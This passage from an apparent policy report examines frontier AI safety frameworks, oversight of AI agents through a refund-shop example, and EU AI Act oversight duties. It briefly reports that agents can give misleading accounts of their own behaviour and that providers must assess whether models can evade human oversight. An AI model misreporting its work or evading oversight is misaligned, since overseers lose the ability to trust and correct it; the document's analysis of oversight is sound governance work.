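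METR's independence had limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or edit their review of the August report, although it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers must largely take them on trust.

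### The AI research level in November 2026

These reviews mattered because Anthropic was approaching the level that version 3.0 had introduced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines that level in two ways. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

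A doubled pace means as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would bring in two. Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and also get three times as much out of it, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If *a* is the acceleration, the gain is

9^*a*

The August report put *a* below 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 using figures from the private version. In Anthropic's example, an *a* of 1.97 rather than 2 would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.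 Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on the performance of current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not reached the threshold. Basing the decision on a forecast is sensible, because by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind the speedup is already done. But it is then unclear whether the outside-review rule applies, because that rule takes effect when a particular model crosses the threshold.

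The declaration gives some support to Anthropic's claim that companies can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when doing so requires less of them. However, the company made the declaration in a filing for its stock market flotation, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, so it may have prompted the admission more than the policy did.

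Amodei announced further steps on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, so a new model could start helping to build its successor before a review of that length ended.

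Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which counts against the harshest reading of the February rewrite. But Anthropic chose the length of each delay and can shorten it, and the company now has shareholders who may want shorter delays. As of 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

### Rules that a company can revise alone

Anthropic's policy has some of the qualities expected of adaptive governance. When readers pointed out that version 3.0 defined the AI research level ambiguously, the company published a clearer definition within six weeks. The European Commission has taken far longer to decide whether to change its compute threshold. Anthropic also keeps old versions of its policy online and gives a reason for each change.

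Anthropic can change a rule just as the rule is about to apply. It narrowed its security standard eight days before relying on it, and it removed a research threshold two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out having reached it. Each change had a respectable explanation, and some amendments made the policy stricter. But the company's board approves every change, while the Trust is only consulted, and Anthropic need not publish a new version before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

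A notice period would help. Anthropic could apply stricter rules at once but looser ones only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change is published. If a rule proved harmful or pointless in the meantime, the Trust or an outside reviewer could approve an exception. The company would keep most of its flexibility but could no longer loosen a threshold for a model it had already built.

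### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two main capability levels. Models with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement need sufficient safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

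Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and tests for early signs that a model is approaching one. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it describes some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. With its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic therefore moved closer to a position Google DeepMind already held.

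OpenAI sets the most conditions on lowering its safeguards, but all three companies give the least careful developer influence over the rest. One careless rival can give OpenAI grounds to lower its safeguards and can also keep Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals from taking effect. A law that applies to every developer would remove that excuse, at least within its territory. Amodei now calls for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, which partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

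### What the law adds

California and the EU have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into duties, and New York and Illinois will follow in January.

| Law | What the largest developers must do | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; review it every year; publish and justify any important change within 30 days | The capability levels, the safeguards, and whether to pause |
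| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a framework similar to California's | Much the same choices |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the Code give the AI Office their framework and keep it up to date | What counts as an acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge the answer |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Publish a framework; undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | The content of the promises |

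Under California's law, a developer that violates its published framework faces a fine, but it can legally weaken its commitments if it revises the framework beforehand and explains why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies another reason to describe their exceptions clearly.

These duties may apply to a different document from the one the public knows. Anthropic, as Williams and Freund mention, has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and it treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore make ambitious promises in one document and put the enforceable ones in another. Williams and Freund also observe that much of the content of Anthropic's new Risk Reports resembles what California and the EU's Code already require companies to send to officials,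 but Anthropic publishes its reports, while California keeps the summaries it receives confidential.

The EU goes furthest in getting companies to commit to stopping. Signatories of its Code promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, so both have accepted a form of the commitment that Anthropic removed from its own policy. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can ask how it applied them and fine a provider whose safeguards fall short of the AI Act.

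Illinois' audits address a different weakness, which is that a company that writes its own rules usually also judges whether it has kept them. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls the law the first state law to require such audits every year. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review does not cover whether the procedures made its models safer. If Illinois' auditors work the same way, a developer that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises a lot. Auditors could reduce that advantage by reporting which promises the company had weakened since the previous audit, and how close its models were to the relevant level when it weakened them.

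## The forms of human oversight

Safety frameworks limit which models a developer releases. Once a system is in use, the organisations that deploy it and the overseers they appoint are largely responsible for catching its mistakes. Overseers can act at very different times, and when they act largely determines what they can still prevent.

Suppose an online clothing shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy, and pays or refuses. It handles 1,000 requests a day, and one supervisor oversees it. In January it makes two kinds of mistake. It refunds €180 for a coat that the customer never sent back, and it refuses refunds for Christmas presents returned after the usual 30 days, although the shop has extended the deadline to 60.

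| Form of oversight | What the overseer sees | What they can do | Errors they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | The policy and past cases, but no actual request | Cap payments, forbid actions, list cases that the agent must hand over | Any that they foresee |
| Approval before action | One request and the agent's proposal | Approve, change or reject it | A mistake in that case |
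| Live supervision | Payments and refusals as they happen | Step in or pause the agent | Those they notice in time |
| Stopping or reversing | An alarm, or a mistake already made | Shut the agent down, cancel a payment | Repetitions, and losses that are still recoverable |
| Review after the fact | Records of many finished cases | Correct cases, change the limits | Future errors of the same kind |
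| Appeal by the person affected | The customer's own account and evidence | Overturn the decision, compensate | Lasting harm to that customer |

### Setting limits beforehand

Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that overseeing an agent has to begin before it acts. Approving every action takes away the independence that made the agent useful, but if a person checks only totals, harm can build up before anyone sees the pattern. They propose that the person in charge write down rules, constraints, values and the conditions for handing a case to a human, then revise them after inspecting the agent's work. For example, a shop whose agent handles refunds might set a 30-day deadline, forbid payments to a new bank account, ask the agent to give loyal customers the benefit of the doubt, and require it to hand over any message that mentions an injury.

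A manager gives a new employee similar instructions, but can also ask whether the employee understands the reasons for them. The employee learns much of the rest from colleagues. An AI agent doesn't learn on the job this way, and a conversation may not change how it behaves, so the manager has to spell out more in advance.

Baum and colleagues identify four points where this can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the shop, the manager might forget to write down the Christmas extension, the agent's settings might encode it wrongly, the agent might ignore it, or the wrong refusals might go unnoticed afterwards.

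Limits are most dependable when they don't rely on the agent's understanding. If the payment system rejects any refund larger than the order, the agent cannot make one, however badly it misreads a message. That limit would not have prevented the €180 loss, since the amount was correct. Requiring the warehouse to scan the returned parcel first would have prevented it, but someone would have had to foresee the need for that rule.

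### Approval before action

Approving everything the agent does would take more than 33 hours a day at two minutes per request. If the supervisor checks only payments above €100, and these make up 6% of requests, the work takes two hours a day. The supervisor would then review the coat payment but not the refusals of the Christmas customers' requests, so the shop would have to require approval for some refusals too. A fraudster could also request €95 repeatedly, so the shop needs to limit the total that one customer can receive.

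The agent also has to ask before it does anything irreversible, because afterwards its question is only a notification, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that, while waiting for an answer, the agent suspend only the steps that depend on the held action, and check the facts again before resuming. While the coat refund waits, the agent can help other customers, but it should make sure that a colleague has not already sent a replacement before it pays the refund.

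Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to approve an agent's actions well, a person must know the task, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee the consequences of the next step. People who receive many approval prompts in a row stop paying close attention, which researchers call "approval fatigue".

### Live supervision

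In live supervision, the agent pays or refuses refunds by itself while a supervisor watches and can correct it. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux regard this as different in kind from approval, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). No refund happens without an approver, so customers wait if the approver goes to lunch. Under live supervision the process runs whether or not the supervisor is there, and the agent would keep paying refunds unchecked.

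Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective kind. This is narrower than common usage, and a supervisor who carefully examines each payment does prevent errors. But their distinction helps explain why a record of approvals is weak evidence of oversight. Because the agent cannot pay until someone clicks to approve, every payment has an approval on record, whether or not anyone read the request.

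Live supervision is better at revealing sudden changes than single mistakes. If refusals double in the first week of January, the supervisor may check a few cases and discover the deadline problem the same day. One wrong payment among hundreds of correct ones will probably go unnoticed. The shop can improve the odds of catching it by holding each payment for an hour before sending it to the bank.

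### Stopping or reversing

A stop button on an AI customer service agent protects only the customers who come after a mistake. Pressing it can also leave work half done, for instance if the agent has promised a refund but not yet paid it. Someone then has to find the unfinished cases and complete them by hand.

Whether the supervisor can reverse a mistake depends on what the agent did. Shop credit is easy to cancel if the customer has not spent it, but a bank transfer may be impossible to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends matching human involvement to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements only once an agent has proved reliable. The shop could let its agent issue credit without approval while still requiring approval for large transfers.

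A control may also have no effect when used. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such controls "pseudo-options". Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An option is still real if it is merely unattractive, as when the supervisor could stop the refund agent on the busiest day of the year but would leave hundreds of customers waiting.

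### Review after the fact

A reviewer who reads finished cases side by side can spot problems that no one could see in a single request. Reading twenty refusals of Christmas presents together makes the deadline problem obvious, and the shop can then pay those customers and correct the agent's instructions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists broader remedies, including retraining the model, redesigning alerts, narrowing what the system may do, and suspending it.

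The reviewer has to read enough cases to find mistakes. If 2% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.98^50), and a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every mistake, which may not be possible from the records. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. If the logged reason for a refusal is "deadline passed", the reviewer still has to compare the dates with the current policy.

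### Appeal by the person affected

Customers know things that the agent and the supervisor don't, such as the date on a post office receipt. To use that knowledge, they need to be told that an AI system was involved, be given reasons they can dispute, and have an effective way to complain. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress should be designed into a system alongside monitoring and technical controls.

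The person who hears the appeal must be able to disagree with the agent. Crick cites a September 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they need permission and time to act on that view. In the shop, the employee could read the customer's evidence before the agent's reasons.

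Appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, since the person who kept both the coat and the €180 will not complain. Some wrongly refused customers will not complain either. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the agent works well, and the shop still has to check its payments another way.

### Scales of agent autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and mentions the levels of driving automation as a later example. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user.

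| Level | User's role | In the refund department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the request and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the employee can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the employee how to treat a torn lining |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the employee only when it is stuck or before listed actions |
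| 5 | Observer | The employee can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

The terms can mislead because a "consultant" is a person on this scale but the AI on an older scale by Morris and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents the two scales side by side.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its ability. For example, a shop could make a very capable agent ask before every payment. They propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add human help step by step until it succeeded often enough. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or used in a new setting.

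A single level is too crude for an agent like the shop's, which may be at level 5 for a €20 refund and level 4 for a €180 one. The scale also defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop that is the customer, but the supervisor oversees the agent. Mitchell and colleagues object that scales of this kind overlook how much attention each role demands. An "approver" sounds less busy than a "collaborator" but has to judge work they took no part in.

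### What the person is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine reasons organisations put people in these positions: correcting errors, keeping operations going when the system fails, justifying decisions, respecting the dignity of those affected, bearing responsibility, showing that someone has acted on a risk, slowing the process down, preserving jobs, and helping people use the system.

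Each purpose requires something different. A supervisor must be able to change a refund in order to correct it. A supervisor who justifies a refusal must understand the reasons for it but does not need the power to alter it. Delay alone is enough to slow down a fraudster, so a supervisor who approves every payment unread after ten minutes still makes mass fraud less convenient, although this corrects no errors. An employee who explains decisions patiently but cannot change them may make wrong refusals easier to accept.

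Human correction can greatly reduce a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. An error rate of 44% is also still unacceptable.

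Oversight is worse when a person is responsible for a system but lacks the power to control it. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that the helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then paid to install a modified version of the system on more destroyers. Crootof and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and those who chose it.

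Blaming a powerless person may not make them more careful. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which purpose a human supervisor serves, or to make companies state it. They suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that give a well-defended account and penalties for those that refuse to give one, because few will admit that they employ someone to take the blame. An inspector could then at least check whether the supervisor has the powers that the stated purpose requires.

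### Four conditions for effective oversight

When the purpose is to reduce risk, Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** they can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a job too dull to follow can prevent.
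- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. A refund supervisor with full authority and perfect records will still let wrong refusals stand if the shop pays a bonus for keeping refunds low. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in recruitment, where one person must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair selection.

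Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions as their test for moral responsibility. If the shop denies its supervisor the power, information or rest that the job requires, it therefore cannot fairly hold the supervisor responsible for the agent's mistakes. The account is vaguer about how much power or knowledge is enough. They defend this by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, but it leaves an inspector without a threshold for judging whether oversight is adequate.

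Measures meant to improve oversight can backfire. For example, if overseers must file a report whenever they overrule a system, they may stop overruling it. An organization could instead ask them for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not they overruled the system.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached control through the debate over autonomous weapons. Their 2018 account, which Crick applies to AI oversight, sets two conditions for control: tracking and tracing.

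A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. Suppose the shop wants to refuse fraudsters. An agent that refuses people who make spelling mistakes, because past fraudsters did, may get many cases right, but it is tracking spelling instead of fraud and would also refuse an honest customer who spells badly.

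Baum and colleagues use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the deadline for an order, and more distant ones, such as a shop's wish to keep its customers' trust. An agent can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones, for example by refusing a loyal customer whose parcel arrived one day late because of a postal strike.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This requirement is not met if the agent's engineers know its weaknesses but consider refunds the shop's business, while the shop's manager accepts responsibility but overestimates the agent. Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision, as it does for a drunk driver who chose to drink. A manager who deployed the agent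 without testing it is still to blame for its mistake, even if they were asleep when it happened.

On this view, control does not require anyone to approve each refund, which supports setting limits beforehand. But control alone does not protect customers. If the manager tells the agent to refuse valid claims and understands exactly what will happen, the agent may still meet both conditions. Customers then need a way to appeal that the manager does not control.

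### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, assumes that overseers will sometimes lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. He borrows a principle from democratic theory: elections and courts exist partly because officials may abuse their power, and these checks give citizens a reason to trust those officials. Laux would build similar distrust into the oversight of AI, mainly in public bodies. Crick sees this as a shift of attention from the individual reviewer to the institution around them.

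Laux distinguishes overseers who shape the original decision from those who correct it later, and wants checks on both. An organisation should justify how it arranges oversight, preferably with evidence that overseers can do the job. It should rotate outside auditors, involve several people in decisions, and limit each body's powers. It should also provide ways to challenge decisions and hold overseers to account, and be open about how oversight works.

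Measures to improve human oversight can conflict. Replacing auditors every year makes them harder to win over but gives them less time to learn how a system fails. Groups can cancel out their members' errors or reinforce them. Laux doubts that pooling two people's judgements improves accuracy much, though a second person may still make dishonesty harder.

The shop could adopt a modest version in which a second employee rechecks a random sample of refunds and refusals each week, including some that the supervisor approved, and a different employee takes over every few months. The extra check would help least where everyone relied on the same records. If the agent wrongly logged the coat as returned, the supervisor and the second employee would both approve the €180 refund unless one of them asked the warehouse.

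## What the law requires of overseers and of those who appoint them

The EU's AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use but not refunds, so the clothing shop can decide for itself how closely to supervise its refund agent. Suppose a hotel chain receives 400 applications for receptionist jobs and asks ChatGPT to rank them. A personnel officer reads the top 20 and invites ten people to interviews. When the postponed rules on high-risk uses like this start in December 2027, Article 14 of the Act will govern how the provider designs the system for human oversight, and Article 26 will govern how the deployer uses it.

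### Article 14: what the system must make possible

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable an overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

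1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The officer might need to know that the rankings are less reliable for translated CVs, and be able to notice if applicants over 50 disappear from the top 20.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Here it could lead the officer to assume that the 21st applicant must be worse than the 20th.
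3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 might mean that an applicant meets the job requirements, or only that the CV resembles those of people the chain hired before.
4. Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. The officer could invite the applicant in 130th place.
5. Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state. If the assistant also sends the rejection letters, stopping it should not leave anyone with a rejection that the officer has already overruled.

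Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. Most of the list concerns two of them, knowledge and power. It barely covers the third, whether overseers are in a fit state to use their knowledge and power, and omits the fourth, whether they want to.

The third item is especially difficult with a chat assistant, which can give a fluent reason for every ranking, though that reason may not reflect how the model arrived at it. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the list assumes an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it, which is often technically difficult with AI agents.

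For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule. The article sets no minimum number of reviewers for recruitment systems.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The hotel chain must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties. The chain must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must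 stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

The chain must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it uses the system on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand. Rejected applicants may have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22* points out. The Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

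The words "authority" and "support" are easy to underestimate. An officer who can click "override" arguably lacks authority if her manager questions her every time she does. The word "necessary" also matters more since July, when the EU weakened the general duty on staff knowledge of AI but still required overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

The Act does not specify who the overseer should be or how an employer should judge competence. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) argues that companies usually pick somebody they already had, including former senior staff who return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. It gives no figures for how common this is.

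### A gap between design and use

As Gardhouse and colleagues read them, the two articles are mismatched: providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but deployers don't have to carry out those measures. They doubt that the duty to follow instructions extends to setting up complex oversight arrangements, and they regard the monitoring duty as little more than passive observation. Deployers would then have the lightest obligations, even though they are closest to the applicants.

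Deployers probably have to implement the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Article 13 requires the provider to describe these measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to take technical and organisational steps to follow those instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would make little sense if they could ignore the measures.

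Much still depends on how the provider words the instructions. If the instructions require a trained recruiter to read every application that the system ranks low, the chain must arrange it. If they require only "appropriate human review", the chain could have one officer review 400 applications in an afternoon and claim to have complied. Providers have a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer wording, since demanding instructions make a product more expensive to use.

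### When a general assistant counts as high-risk

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such, so the model inside ChatGPT carries no Article 14 duties. ChatGPT itself is a system, and whether it is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that this purpose can be hard to determine for general-purpose systems and agents.

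The latest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system then counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

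The law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes a different view, arguing that users define the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot because they decide what to do with them. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. It would also let a company sell an assistant for every purpose without taking responsibility for any of them. The EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, with a final version to follow, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

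Having a human make the final decision does not change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and that the AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, so having oversight does not exempt a system from the classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final choice, provided that the tool's output heavily influences who advances.

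The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means evaluating personal characteristics automatically, as in ranking applicants by their suitability. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid this rule. If one agent extracts details from CVs, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections, the Commission would assess all three as a single system.

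### Who owes what when an employer ranks applicants

Under the draft guidelines, the answer for the hotel chain depends largely on what OpenAI writes about ChatGPT.

| | OpenAI's materials leave recruitment open | OpenAI's materials clearly exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the high-risk system | OpenAI | The hotel chain |
| Designs the system for oversight (Article 14) | OpenAI | The hotel chain |
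| Documents the system and assesses its compliance | OpenAI | The hotel chain |
| Appoints overseers and monitors use (Article 26) | The hotel chain | The hotel chain |
| What OpenAI owes the chain | Instructions that cover limitations and oversight measures | Very little, unless the two agree otherwise |

In the second case, the hotel chain becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose and so made the system high-risk. It would then have to manage risks, prepare technical documentation and register the system, in addition to its duties as a deployer. Few hotel chains could do this for a system whose inner workings they cannot see.

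OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited customers from automating important employment decisions without human review, which implies that they could automate those decisions if a person reviewed them. By the Commission's reasoning, requiring human review would not keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk category, because the review does not change the system's purpose. To put the duties for high-risk systems on its customers, OpenAI would have to prohibit all use of ChatGPT for recruitment and stop promoting it for that purpose.

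The July amendment was meant to help companies in the hotel chain's position. The European Union's new text of Article 25 requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception could apply to most general-purpose assistants. Under the draft guidelines, an assistant avoids high-risk status only if its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, and a provider that does so will usually also meet the condition for the exception.

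The hotel chain's one other route is through Article 25, which also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its parts, setting out the information and access the provider needs. This could cover OpenAI, but OpenAI has little reason to sign an agreement that supports a use it prohibits, and a hotel chain has little power to insist.

To understand the system's limitations, the officer would want information that is missing, such as how often the system ranks a qualified applicant too low, whether the same CV gets the same score twice, and whether a name or a gap in employment changes the result. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which language models that screened CVs disadvantaged applicants by gender and race. They argue that the Act's disclosure rules for model providers are not detailed enough to support hands-on oversight, although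 their general duty to give downstream companies what they need for compliance arguably covers some facts about bias. It is unclear whether a chain that only uses ChatGPT, without building a product on the model, could rely on that duty.

The chain could find out some of this by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, but not why the scores differ or whether next month's update will change them. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Under the principle of control, OpenAI should test the model for bias and share the results, since nobody else can correct the model, while the chain should answer for how its officer uses the ranking.

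As the law stands, an employer is safer buying a specialised recruitment tool whose seller accepts the provider's duties. The seller may depend on the same model, but it has more technical staff and a better chance of negotiating a useful agreement. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who becomes a provider, which could settle less clear cases, such as a recruiter who pastes a dozen CVs into an assistant without telling anyone.

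### What the Code of Practice requires

A different part of the Act sets duties for providers of the most capable models. Signatories to the Code of Practice must assess four risks for each model with systemic risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Providers must consider whether a model can evade human oversight and how much oversight it will have in use. They must also test it in realistic conditions, including as an agent with tools, because a model that behaves well in a conversation may behave differently over a long task.

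The Code gives much less guidance on how to manage the risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it barely addresses the oversight of agents beyond a brief reference to making a model's reasoning transparent, and it specifies neither oversight procedures nor model-level emergency stops. A provider could therefore identify loss of control as a serious danger, choose its own safeguards and argue that they are appropriate. Unfair rankings of job applicants are not among the four risks, so a signatory need not assess them unless they meet the Act's general test for systemic risk.

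The Code also uses "oversight" to mean supervision within the provider's own company. The European Commission's study of this commitment lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, checking independently that the management works, and overseeing the whole. The provider must also promote a healthy risk culture. These arrangements could help if engineers and sales managers disagree about releasing a model, but they don't help the personnel officer, who works for a customer.

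### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they can tell, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but think lawmakers imposed the duty on the wrong party, or at least should have imposed it on others too.

The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and it controls the screen and the instructions. But research also links the bias to workload, training, tiredness, task complexity and whether people must answer for the outcome, and the hotel chain controls most of these. Even if ChatGPT displayed a warning above every ranking, the officer would still accept the ranking if she had 400 applications to finish by five o'clock. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue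 that its requirements of competence, training and support should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers would also have to address the causes they control. That reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

Laux and Ruschemeier are also concerned about the word "aware" in Article 14. A provider may treat displaying a notice as enough to meet the duty, although knowing about a bias does not necessarily reduce it. Some useful measures, such as giving an officer fewer files, work without making her more aware. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore interpret the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

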